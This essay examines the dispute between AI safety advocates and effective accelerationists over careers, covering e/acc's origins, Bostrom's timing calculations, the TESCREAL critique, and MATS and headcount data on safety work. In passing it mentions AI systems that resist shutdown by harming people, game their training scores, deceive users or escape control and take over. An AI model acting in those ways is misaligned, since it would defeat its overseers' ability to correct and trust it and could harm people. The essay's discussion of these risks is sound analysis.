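# The Dispute Between AI Safety Advocates and Accelerationists over Talent and Careers

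## The two camps and why they compete for the same people

The AI safety movement consists of the researchers, advocates, funders and training programmes that work to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including human extinction. Accelerationists want companies to develop AI faster and governments to put few restrictions on it. The two camps disagree about regulation, the odds of catastrophe and careers. Accelerationists say that able people who go into AI safety waste their talent and delay large benefits, such as new medicines. Safety advocates answer that far too few people work on the risks. The advocates disagree among themselves about whether to work at frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable models (the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind).

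### How AI safety became a career

According to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, "AI safety" used to mean practical matters such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. Researchers have since adopted the phrase for a newer field, which tries to make AI systems follow their programmers' intentions and keep them from harming people to avoid being shut down. That field began more with philosophical argument than engineering. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces it to two writers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that superhuman AI could turn out so well or so badly that work on aligning it with human aims has to come first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the "rationalist" community of people trying to reason more clearly, holds that any superintelligence built with current methods will escape control and wipe out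 humanity.

Arguments like these give few people practical work to do. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by researchers from Google, OpenAI and two universities, broke the worry into five problems that machine-learning specialists could start on: avoiding harmful side effects, preventing systems from gaming the score engineers train them on, overseeing work too large for humans to check, exploring safely, and handling conditions unlike those in training. The paper's first-named author, Dario Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic.

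Much of the early staff and money came from effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. One of its founding texts is a 1972 essay by the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued that a child ten yards away has no stronger claim on our help than a stranger ten thousand miles away. Singer was writing about money, but effective altruists soon applied the same reasoning to jobs, because for most people forty years of work is a bigger resource than anything they will donate. In 2011 a group that collected giving pledges joined with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity named after the length of a working life, to form the Centre for Effective Altruism.

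Effective altruists often compare problems by importance, tractability (how much of the problem extra effort would solve) and neglectedness (how little effort it gets already). Neglectedness mattered a lot to the case for AI safety careers, because one more person should achieve more on a problem few people work on than in a crowded field. In the 2010s, someone who believed that AI might cause human extinction, and who saw how few people were working to prevent it, had a moral reason to change jobs. To people with this belief, becoming an ordinary software engineer started to look like a moral mistake. Many other effective altruists did not share the belief and kept working on malaria or factory farming.

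### The reply of 2022

In May 2022 an anonymous Twitter account named Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc. Nadia Asparouhova reports in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* that the first responses ranged from enthusiasm to confusion about what it was. The name is a jab at effective altruism, and Mother Jones describes the movement as a repudiation of it. E/acc supporters call their opponents "doomers" or "decels", short for decelerationists.

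The founders soon supplied a doctrine. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff claimed that thermodynamics favours civilisations that capture more energy, that markets find uses for a new technology better than planners do, and that regulation gets in the way. The notes contrast this with the "anti-AGI factions of EA". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Beff also gave career advice, arguing that consciousness must move into non-biological hardware to spread beyond Earth, and that working directly on the technology for this is "one of the best ways" to speed up the growth of civilisation. Effective altruists also recommend careers by how much they advance a goal, whether or not they share this goal.

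Forbes revealed in December 2023 that Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google, ran the account. By then e/acc, which began as a joke among anonymous posters, had gained the support of the wealthy investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, who added "e/acc" to their social media profiles.

### Five positions under two labels

The labels "safety" and "acceleration" are poor guides to what a given person wants, because they cover at least five positions that lead to different advice for a talented engineer.

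Supporters of a pause want the leading companies to stop training stronger systems, at least for a while. In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month halt on models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) lists Elon Musk among the signers and notes that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were absent. Yudkowsky went further and wrote in Time that stopping the danger might require an airstrike on a rogue data centre. On this view, even a safety job at a frontier AI company is hard to defend.

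Safety researchers inside those companies often share the fear but draw the opposite conclusion about where to work. Many think someone will build AGI whatever they do, so careful people should be present when it happens. This group and the first sometimes overlap. Musk signed the pause letter in March and by July had announced his own AI company, xAI.

The accelerationist camp includes committed e/acc believers and market-minded investors, who are allied more by policy than by belief. The believers want a particular future. Beff, for example, professes no special loyalty to biological life and calls the wish to keep intelligence in human form "awfully anthropocentric". The investors want fewer rules and easier company mergers, and several welcomed the prospect of both after Donald Trump won the 2024 election. An investor can want both without having an opinion about the thermodynamics of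 civilisation.

The fifth position, which the labels obscure most, belongs to people who accept EA's principles and want AI sooner. A calculation with made-up numbers shows how someone could hold both views. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that getting advanced AI a year earlier would prevent 1% of one year's deaths. A year's delay would then mean 600,000 more deaths. If we count only the eight billion people now alive, the delay is justified when it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than about one in 13,000. An effective altruist who counts only those people and expects a smaller reduction should favour speed. One who also counts future generations will accept the delay for a far smaller reduction in risk. Both use the same method, but they differ over whom to count and how much a year's delay would reduce the risk, and nobody has a good way to measure that reduction.

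### Why one person can work for either side

Safety researchers and researchers trying to make AI models more capable both need to know how to train large models, run experiments on them and work out why they behave as they do. In policy, someone who understands both AI models and legislatures can draft a licensing law for a safety group or critique it for a trade association. The two camps also recruit in the same places. EA is strongest at elite universities in the United States and Britain and around the technology industry of the San Francisco Bay Area, where AI companies do much of their hiring.

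The two camps also read some of the same material. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* describes the rationalist forum LessWrong as the place that took AGI seriously before the mainstream did. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, reportedly organised a LessWrong reading group while he was still at the payments company Stripe. So some of the same people encountered the worry about AI and the ambition to build it at about the same time.

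Both camps describe the competition in terms that come largely from economics and from EA. *Capabilities work* is work whose main effect is to make AI systems more able. *Safety work* is work whose main aim is to reduce harm. Because the first is defined by its effect and the second by its aim, a single project can be both, just as brakes fitted to prevent crashes can also let people drive faster.

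This has already happened on a large scale. Paul Christiano, who also co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, was one of the main architects of reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and engineers train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Christiano wanted a way to teach a machine goals that nobody can write down as a formula. The method also helped turn raw language models into chatbots that people would pay for, so both camps could reasonably count it among their achievements. Christiano later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

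The remaining terms concern what a career choice changes. *Opportunity cost* is the value of the best alternative a person gives up. For someone who could have worked an overtime shift, an evening at the cinema costs the shift's pay as well as the ticket. *Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happens if someone acts and what would have happened otherwise. The fourth passer-by to phone an ambulance for the same accident is being kind but doesn't change the outcome. *Replaceability* is the degree to which someone else would have done the same job about as well. A supermarket can replace a cashier within days, but an island that loses its only doctor may wait a year for another.

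The same reasoning applies to an AI company. If its second-choice candidate would do 90% as much as its first choice, hiring the first choice adds only the remaining 10%. Even this is too simple, because the second choice then goes to work somewhere else. An engineer is equally replaceable whether they take a job or turn it down, so the calculation poses a problem for both camps. Accelerationists who complain of talent diversion, the alleged loss to AI development when able people choose safety, must assume those people are hard to replace. Otherwise the companies fill the posts and lose little. Safety advocates who urge people to refuse company jobs must assume the same, because turning down a job that someone equally good will take doesn't slow development.

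### The view that both camps are one family

Some critics think the two camps are closely related. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven ideologies they regard as a bundle: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four share hopes for enhanced humans, superhuman machines and life in space. Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

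In the paper behind DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres argue that the drive to build AGI is rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that its backers use talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to escape accountability. They also argue on engineering grounds, as Jaiswal (2025) summarises in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, that nobody can make a system safe when its uses are undefined, so developers should build systems with well-defined purposes instead. Torres compared the two camps in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* in December 2023, writing that on a map of ideologies five feet across, accelerationism and EA would lie "about an inch apart". AI ethics, the study of harms such as algorithmic bias and worker exploitation, would be about three feet away.

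Ethics researchers have long said that the safety movement draws talent, money and attention away from harms that are already happening. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) cites the $336 million that Coefficient Giving, the large philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, had put into AI alignment research. Accelerationists agree with ethics researchers on little else, but they also think the safety movement is hiring people who should be doing more useful work.

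Roytburg and Miller gathered papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics, and mapped who had written with whom. They found that 83.1% of co-authorship links joined people in the same category, although 51% of researchers with at least two papers had a mixed record by the study's keyword score. The two fields were nearly equal in size, with 2,874 papers purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics. The study is decent evidence that the groups keep apart. It has little bearing on whether safety has taken researchers or grants that ethics would otherwise have had, because co-authorship data doesn't show that.

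The fullest reply to the TESCREAL argument is Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to EA. Brennan grants a good deal of the argument. Yudkowsky and Andreessen do share assumptions that most people would find odd, including that human minds are not unique, that the future will get very strange very quickly, and that humanity's descendants should spread among the stars. But Brennan points out that Republicans and Democrats share assumptions too, and that a medieval peasant would notice those before noticing any difference. Brennan thinks it is a mistake to treat the premises of a conversation as a creed that everyone in it holds. Many effective altruists worry about AI and have no interest in transhumanism. Brennan adds that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, possibly a permanent one, so on the policy most important to this dispute, Torres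 is closer to Yudkowsky than Andreessen is.

The two camps do resemble each other, and some accelerationists readily say so. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, which supports the movement, says it is really about everything that people used to discuss on the extropian mailing lists. But the small distance Torres sees between the camps is the wrong measure for a dispute about careers. Two people can agree that AI is the most important technology of their lifetimes and give a graduating student opposite advice because of it. If anything, the shared belief makes the competition fiercer, since both camps think it matters when a gifted researcher joins the other side.

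Tracing the two camps' origins leaves three questions open. Do safety careers take people away from AI development, or would most of those people have done something else or advanced AI anyway? If they do, is that a loss, given the potential benefits and dangers of faster AI? Who controls the jobs and money that determine where these people work?

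## The accelerationists' case against the safety movement and its careers

Two people made most of the accelerationist case. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist behind the Beff Jezos account, set out the theory in the founding notes of July 2022 and in long interviews afterwards. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, brought it to a much larger audience with two essays in 2023, "Why AI Will Save the World" in June and "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October.

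Neither accelerationist wrote mainly about careers, but their complaints add up to a case against working in AI safety. They argue that safety work delays a technology that would save lives, that its professionals make their living by spreading alarm, that its message harms the young people who believe it, and that its rules would hand power to a few governments and companies. Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the rest. The claim about delay is the strongest and the only one anyone can quantify.

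### The cost of delay

In the manifesto, Andreessen wrote that slowing AI down will cause deaths and that letting people die this way is "a form of murder", the phrase in the headline of 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”*. The accusation is too broad. An investor who backs a games studio instead of a drug company also lets people die, and nobody calls that murder. The accusation would apply equally to anyone who speeds up AI and so raises the chance that it kills everyone. The argument is still serious without the word "murder". If AI could cure fatal diseases, delaying it would let people die whom it could have saved.

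*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) uses a figure of about 170,000 deaths a day, or roughly 60 million a year. The assumption most generous to the accelerationists is that advanced AI would end all deaths the moment it arrived. In that case, 60 million of the eight billion people now alive would die because of a year's delay, and the delay would save as many lives on average as it lost if it cut the chance of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points.

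This is slightly unfair to delay, because some of the people who die during the extra year would have died in the catastrophe anyway. Call the risk of extinction *p*, the number of people now alive *N*, the number who die in a year *D*, and the cut in risk that a year's work buys *d*. Launching now leaves (1 − *p*) × *N* people alive on average. Launching a year later leaves (1 − *p* + *d*) × (*N* − *D*). The two are equal when

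*d* = (1 − *p*) × *D* / (*N* − *D*)

The break-even cut is about 0.6 points if the starting risk is 20%, and a little under 0.4 points if it is 50%.

The answer depends much more on how many deaths AI would prevent and on which people are counted. The table below uses the simple version of the calculation, and its last row assumes that a year's delay does not harm people born later.

| Who counts | Deaths AI would prevent | Cut in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
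|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 1% | 0.0075 points (1 in 13,000) |
| People now alive | 10% | 0.075 points (1 in 1,300) |
| People now alive | All | 0.75 points (1 in 130) |
| People now alive and 800 billion future people | All | 0.0074 points (1 in 13,000) |

The "all deaths" rows greatly overstate AI's effect on deaths in the first years after it arrives. Doctors would still need to test new treatments, and factories would need to make them. For this reason, Bostrom expects even systems close to AGI to have little immediate effect on death rates.

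Some safety advocates want to speed up narrow scientific tools, such as the protein-structure program AlphaFold, and slow down general systems, in order to get the medical benefits without the danger. Accelerationists reply that medicine depends on the rest of the economy. Doubling medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because they need liquid helium on a scale that no industry could then supply. On this view, only AI that can do most kinds of work would greatly speed up medicine, and safety advocates fear that kind of AI most. This is a good argument against hoping to separate the benefits completely from the risks, but accelerationists who make it also concede that both come from the same abilities.

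### Bostrom's later work on timing

Nick Bostrom, whose arguments helped found the AI safety field, has now made the most careful case for speed. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, and argues that refusing the surgery because it might be fatal ignores the danger of the disease.

The simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average without superintelligence. Bostrom supposes that with it, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A launch with a probability *x* of killing everyone then lengthens the average life if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, or *x* is below 97%. This limit is so high almost entirely because of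 the 1,400-year figure. If AI added only 20 years to the existing 40, the same formula would put the limit at 33%.

Most people in the dispute, however, aren't arguing about whether to launch "now or never". Bostrom's second model assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time and calculates the best time to launch. Unless the starting risk is very high and safety research is slow, the best delay is usually a few years or less. Very fast and very slow safety progress both point to an early launch, the former because the risk soon falls and the latter because waiting reduces it so little.

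Bostrom's model makes waiting look worse than it is because it assumes a constant death rate. At a constant rate that leaves people 40 more years on average, 1 in 40 die each year, or 200 million of the world's eight billion people. The real number is about 60 million, since much of the world's population is young, so for short delays the model counts about three times as many deaths as would really occur. If the starting risk is 20% and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is less than a year with Bostrom's death rate but about ten years with the death rate of the people actually alive.

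Other additions can lengthen or shorten the best delay. Discounting distant years of life usually lengthens it, and so does assuming that people value a tenth century of life less than a fifth decade. Expecting life after AI to be much better shortens it. Old or sick people have reason to want an earlier launch than young, healthy people do. If researchers were about to slow ageing without superintelligence, waiting 50 years might make sense. Critics complain that Bostrom examines this possibility without estimating how likely it is.

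In many scenarios, Bostrom favours moving quickly until AGI exists and then pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it widely ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"), because safety researchers should learn fastest once they can study the real system. This is very different from the accelerationists' usual advice. The pause is worthwhile only if people are ready to use it and someone with authority is willing to hold back a finished product when the tests go badly. Bostrom also introduced the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* with a warning that it leaves out important factors, including an analysis aimed at minimising extinction risk.

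### When future people count

Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" provides that missing analysis. It begins with an argument an accelerationist could make. The stars are burning energy that could support people, so every year humanity delays colonising space wastes an enormous number of possible lives. Bostrom estimates that the reachable universe could support more than 10²³ people.

Counting future generations reverses the conclusion. If humanity's future could last a billion years, a year's delay loses about one billionth of it, whereas extinction loses all of it. A year's delay is then worth accepting if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than one in a billion, and a cut of one percentage point would justify waiting ten million years. This threshold is more than seven million times lower than the 0.75-point threshold for people now alive, and almost any useful safety research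 would meet it.

Some accelerationists who know this argument well reject this step. They point out that Bostrom's calculation applies to an asteroid impact, which would leave a dead planet. An AI that killed humanity would presumably survive, and it might build a civilisation and spread to the stars. The loss would then be eight billion lives, which is terrible but no longer astronomical, and the threshold would return to about 0.75 points. They add that an AI able to kill everyone would need the kind of technology that could also cure ageing, so the stakes are large on both sides.

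The usual answer to the replacement argument is that a civilisation of machines might contain nobody who feels anything, or might pursue goals that nobody should want. Accelerationists see no good reason to believe that only biological brains can be conscious. But the replacement argument works only if a person is almost certain that the successors' future would be as good as ours. If someone thinks there is even a 1% chance that it would be worthless, the threshold is one in ten million, which is still far smaller than 0.75 points.

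The accelerationists' other objection is stronger. Experts struggle to predict what a housing policy will do in twenty years, so it is hard to see how anybody could know what delaying AI by a year will do in a billion years. To rely on Bostrom's numbers, a safety advocate has to show that delay would permanently improve the future, not just postpone the day when machines run the world. Safety advocates can correctly reply that extinction is one of the few events whose long-run effect is easy to predict, because extinct species don't come back, but this doesn't show that a particular delay would prevent extinction.

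When only people now alive are counted, the dispute is over quantities of ordinary size. The accelerationists who make these objections would gladly accept a year's delay for a ten-percentage-point cut in extinction risk, but would refuse a ten-year delay for a one-point cut. Both choices fit the arithmetic, by which a one-year delay must cut the risk by at least 0.75 points to be worthwhile, and a ten-year delay by about 7.5. They disagree with the safety movement because they think the risk is very low to begin with and that waiting would hardly reduce it.

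### Paid to be alarmed

Andreessen explains more bluntly why so many people disagree. In the June 2023 essay, as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported, he called the fear of AI a moral panic spread by "Baptists" and "Bootleggers". The economist Bruce Yandle had introduced the pair to explain laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported because they thought drinking was wrong and bootleggers supported because they sold illegal alcohol. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists sincerely fear AI and the Bootleggers are executives who would profit from regulation that keeps out competitors.

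He then argued that some of the apparent Baptists also have a financial motive, because safety experts, ethicists and risk researchers now form a profession whose members are "paid to be doomers". Accelerationists in government later made a similar charge. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, blamed public hostility to the technology on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex".

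This argument is partly right. A safety organisation that concluded the danger was small would have trouble raising money, and its staff might be slow to reach that conclusion. But investors in AI companies also have a financial reason to think AI is safe, and the sums are much larger. Discounting safety researchers' opinions because of their pay would mean discounting Andreessen's too. Pay also can't explain why Yudkowsky and Bostrom were worrying about AI before AI safety was a profession.

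Andreessen's better objection in the same essay is about evidence. He asked what observation would prove the believers in catastrophe wrong, and complained that they mostly answer that nobody can prove it won't happen. Nobody can run an experiment on human extinction, and the prediction that AI will save the world is no easier to test in advance. But safety researchers can test the steps that might lead to extinction, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposed.

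The quarrel over paying people to raise the alarm about AI became more personal in 2026, when safety groups began recruiting internet celebrities. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described an event in Berkeley, organised by a programme called the Frame Fellowship, where creators who normally made videos about romance novels or tech tips learned how to warn people about rogue AI. In July, another programme, Plz Don't Kill Us, brought nearly 60 video makers to live for a month at Lighthaven, a former hotel in Berkeley where rationalists hold conferences. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, paid part of the cost. According to Gazetteer SF's *Aella wants to know how you’d defile a cow*, the creators paid nothing to take part and received $2,000 each.

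Andreessen responded to the call for applications by writing that the "inner party" of AI doomerism was "a Berkeley lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money", as quoted in Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us*. Most of the participants and organisers Transformer asked about such criticism shrugged. One participant, Camden, agreed that manufacturing a seemingly grassroots movement "does fit the technical definition". Another, Wyn, said that artists have always needed someone's money and that audiences still decide whether they like the result.

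The details of the month support part of Andreessen's charge. Participants had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day, on any subject they liked, and the organisers went out of their way to tell them that it needn't be AI. Ronny Fernandez, who ran the programme with the writer Aella, said he would encourage videos arguing against the risk. But Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of them and never saw one. An organiser who works for the institute hoped to get more views per dollar than advertising would, and to have friendly celebrities to call on later. So this was an attempt to buy influence, if a chaotic one. On the other hand, a free room and $2,000 make a poor grift for the participants, and one of the funders was public. (Transformer isn't a neutral observer here, since its publisher trains journalists to cover AI, but its account is hardly flattering.)

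Accelerationists recruit communicators too. In January 2026 Andreessen's firm, a16z, started an eight-week New Media Fellowship for "operators, creators, and storytellers" that could lead to a job at one of the companies it invests in. Verdon had explained the thinking years earlier in AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos*. He said that an engineer who ignores culture leaves other people to decide which technologies the public will buy and vote for, and that he had taken on e/acc as a second mission for this reason. Both camps pay people to persuade the public, and these payments are not evidence about how dangerous AI is.

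### Fear and the people who believe it

Part of the complaint about young people is that talk of doom demoralizes them. Andreessen wrote in the manifesto that society has suffered "a mass demoralization campaign for six decades", as 404 Media quoted him, and he counted talk of existential risk as part of it. In March 2023 he discussed e/acc online with Verdon and another of its founders, who posts as bayeslord. In the transcript, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), the speakers call belief in doom toxic to those who hold it. One of them credited e/acc's ideas with an escape from "a nihilistic rabbit hole", although the despair in that story came from the eventual heat death of the universe, not AI.

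Accelerationists might argue to a student choosing a career that people who expect the world to end soon may stop planning for the future or devote their twenties to a cause out of dread. In 2026, Andreessen advised young people to become as productive as they can with AI tools instead.

Some people on the safety side admit the damage is real. Tyler Alterman, who spent the 2010s working in effective altruism and took part in the Berkeley residency, told Transformer that many effective altruists concerned with AI turn themselves into a "cause robot, a cause zombie", and added, "Which I did to myself." Fernandez said that a fellowship will become an indoctrination camp by accident unless its organisers try hard to prevent it.

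Estimates of how much harm fear of AI does, and to how many people, are still guesses. Fortune (2023) noted that critics faulted the manifesto for its lack of data, and data would help here. But even good data on distress would not settle the main question, which is whether the danger is real. Doctors tell patients they have cancer, even though the news is upsetting, because it may be true and the patient can act on it. If the danger from AI is imaginary, the distress does no good, but if it is real, the distress is a reason to break the news more kindly and to look after the people who work on the problem.

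### Who would hold the power

Verdon's objection to safety rules begins with biology. In the founding notes, Beff cites the geneticist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. Beff concludes that a civilisation adapts best when many companies try many things. He argues that regulators suppress this variety, using crude models of a system too chaotic for anyone to predict. He also argues that a hierarchy has a single point of failure, since corruption at the top spreads to everything below.

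Some accelerationists argue that competition weeds out failures and keeps what works. Bad restaurants close while good ones stay, and natural selection kills off the less fit while the population survives. But selection can't improve a population that a single failure wipes out. Other accelerationists observe that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong. This was possible with aeroplanes because they crash one at a time. Both arguments are sound if AI's failures will be local and survivable, and the two camps disagree about whether they will be.

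The notes also turn their claim about thermodynamics into an instruction to follow the "will of the universe". A reader replied with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients back. An outcome isn't good just because the universe tends towards it, and that tendency gives no one a reason to change jobs. If physics guarantees the outcome, as some later accelerationists also say of technology in general, one more engineer won't change it.

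Andreessen's version is more practical. He says the Bootleggers want the government to license a handful of AI companies and protect them from start-ups and from open-source software, which anyone can copy and change. In Andreessen and Casado (2023), *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado*, he and a partner at his firm argue that the free market should decide AI's future. The firm invests in start-ups that would have to obey such rules, and has since funded political campaigns against the rules. But economists have long worried about incumbents who welcome regulation, because large companies can afford more lawyers.

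Safety advocates answer that legislators can exempt small companies. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, was aimed at models costing more than $100 million to train. Advocates also argue that an unregulated race would concentrate power anyway, because very few companies can pay for the computers needed for the strongest models.

This reply works well for modest rules but less well for the most ambitious proposals. According to Bostrom's summary of their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want nations to enforce a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Whoever enforced the ban would need to monitor data centres and researchers worldwide. Someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain without a ban may accept such an authority, but accelerationists are right that it would have a lot of power.

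### What follows for one person's job

The harm of delaying advanced AI is added up across all of humanity, but one person's choice of job changes its arrival date only slightly. Suppose 10,000 equally productive people need ten years to build an AI that will end all deaths. If one of them left for safety work and was not replaced, the project would take about nine hours longer. If the company hired a replacement who did 90% as much, the delay would be a little under an hour. At 170,000 deaths a day, each hour of delay would mean about 7,000 deaths.

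If 1,000 equally productive safety researchers together lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point, each would account for a reduction of one in 100,000. If a replacement would have achieved 90% of that, each researcher's added contribution is one in a million, or about 8,000 lives when counting only the eight billion people now alive. The two careers come out nearly equal, and trivial changes to the invented numbers would put either one ahead. Someone who counts future people as Bostrom did in 2003 will choose safety with almost any numbers, while someone who thinks safety research achieves nothing will choose to build.

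The accelerationists' argument gives an able engineer a reason to consider building AI, even if the engineer cares only about saving lives. It doesn't show that safety work in itself leads to more deaths. Someone who campaigns for a pause has to justify the deaths that occur during the delay. But a researcher who finds out why a model deceives its users may not delay AI at all, and may even bring the launch forward by making the model safe enough sooner.

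Turning down a safety job does not necessarily speed up a cure. The figure of 7,000 lives in the example applies only to someone who would otherwise have helped build the AI that ends disease. Patients lose nothing when an engineer chooses safety if that engineer would otherwise have worked at a bank or on ad placement.

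## Safety fellowships and headcounts: does safety work take people from AI development?

Much of the evidence about who enters safety research, and what they do afterwards, comes from MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers. It began in late 2021 with about five people and now counts 631 alumni.

### How MATS picks and trains its fellows

MATS fellows spend 12 weeks in Berkeley or London on their own research project. Their mentors work at safety nonprofits, universities and AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, and most also meet weekly with a research manager who helps when the project gets stuck. Fellows receive $19,200, housing, travel, and lunch and dinner on weekdays. They can then apply to continue for another 6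 to 12 months at $7,680 a month, and about 80% of those who apply succeed.

The stipend works out to about $83,000 a year. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, MATS co-executive director Ryan Kidd guessed that a junior software engineer at a frontier AI company earns around $350,000. Someone who could already get that job gives up a lot of money to become a fellow, though the stipend may be a raise for a graduate student.

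MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 126 of the 2,203 people who applied for summer 2026 received offers, or 5.7%. A language model screened out about a tenth of the applicants and graded the rest. For experimental research, half of the score came from research skills, 35% from technical ability and 15% from soft skills. The 804 people who passed this stage chose mentors to apply to, and the mentors invited 519 of them to a test or interview and ranked 189. The roughly 2,000 applicants who did not receive offers could still work in AI development.

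A place at MATS is weak evidence that AI development has lost an unusually good engineer. MATS (2026) compared applications with mentors' later ratings and found that scores on a standard coding test helped predict who got in but not how well they performed. In three earlier cohorts, the whole application explained between 8% and 34% of the differences in mentors' ratings. Applications predict ratings poorly partly because mentors rate only the people who got in, who are already similar. Even so, many rejected applicants would probably have done about as well, so a fellow is fairly replaceable.

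### What fellows did before and after

Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that the median fellow is 27. About 20% have no bachelor's degree yet, and about 15% already have a doctorate. These figures don't show where fellows worked before or would have worked instead, which matters most for talent diversion. A 27-year-old with a master's degree in machine learning might have left Google to join MATS, or might have chosen it over a hedge fund.

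MATS reviewed the fellows who stayed on after the spring 2024 programme and reported that most had hoped to join a frontier AI company, but it found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded. Within five months, 61% were working full-time on AI safety, many of them as independent researchers, and 17% had not found a job. So the companies were turning these people down at that time. But this is one small group, and the companies have hired many people since.

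The newest alumni figures are more encouraging for MATS. Of alumni who finished before 2026, 75% work in AI safety or security. At the start of the year, when it had 446 alumni, MATS put the share at about 80%. Neither figure measures how many work at frontier AI companies, because a safety researcher at Anthropic counts the same as one at a charity.

MATS asked alumni about their employers in a 2025 survey, and the results list between 50% and 100% of each cohort under "frontier lab". These figures are nearly useless as a measure of company employment, because most of the same people are also listed as staff of AI safety organisations and the results define neither category. The 123 respondents were also volunteers, who tended to be the more successful alumni.

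MATS may turn some would-be AI developers into safety researchers, and may give other people the skills and contacts to become AI developers. Its published figures can't show which group is larger.

### How many people work on AI safety?

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) is the best recent count of the whole movement. Stephen McAleese listed every AI safety organisation he could find, visited their websites and estimated how many full-time workers each had. He counted about 1,100 people in total, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other work. In 2022 he had estimated 400.

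The count has errors in both directions, though the omissions are probably larger. One organisation, Apart Research, appears twice in the technical list, once with 10 staff and once with 40. A researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence pointed out that perhaps only a quarter of the 25 people listed there work on the relevant risks. Another reader objected that McAleese had counted only employees of self-described AI safety organisations, which leaves out many academics and most of China, and McAleese agreed. He also counted only 15 technical safety researchers at OpenAI and 40 at Anthropic.

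A later tally found many more safety staff inside the companies, but the number was still small. Olson (2026) wrote in a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, that the people making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". The website Mentat gives the figures as 373 people at four companies, or 3.4% of their staff, and notes that the column doesn't define a safety role. Someone who removes abusive posts and someone who studies deception in language models could both qualify. Adding all 373 to McAleese's total, which already includes some of them, still gives fewer than 1,500. Using a looser definition that includes researchers at universities and large companies, the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours estimates "several thousand people", according to EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources*.

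Counts of research papers also suggest that the field is small and its boundaries are unclear. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that AI safety papers grew from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of the papers accepted at the conferences it covered, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. *Brainrot* (2026), which searched titles and abstracts for keywords, put the 2025 share at about 12%. The percentages in *Whose Safety?* imply that papers on all other topics nearly tripled over the same period, from roughly 6,800 to 18,700. The rest of AI research therefore grew substantially alongside safety work, although competition for researchers may have slowed that growth.

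### What if they all switched sides?

An extreme example makes the claim about talent diversion easier to judge. If every safety worker moved to capabilities work tomorrow, the capabilities workforce would grow by a fraction equal to the number of safety workers divided by the number of people already there.

The second number is hard to estimate. EA Crux Project's *AI Talent Market Dynamics* gives a rough guess of 5,000 to 10,000 top AI researchers worldwide. If Olson's 373 people are 3.4% of the staff at four companies, those companies employ about 11,000 people, including lawyers and salespeople. The wider industry employs many more, so the last row of the table uses an assumed total of 100,000.

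| People already in capabilities work (assumed) | 600 technical safety workers join | All 1,100 safety workers join | 600 join and each does the work of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 12% | 22% | 36% |
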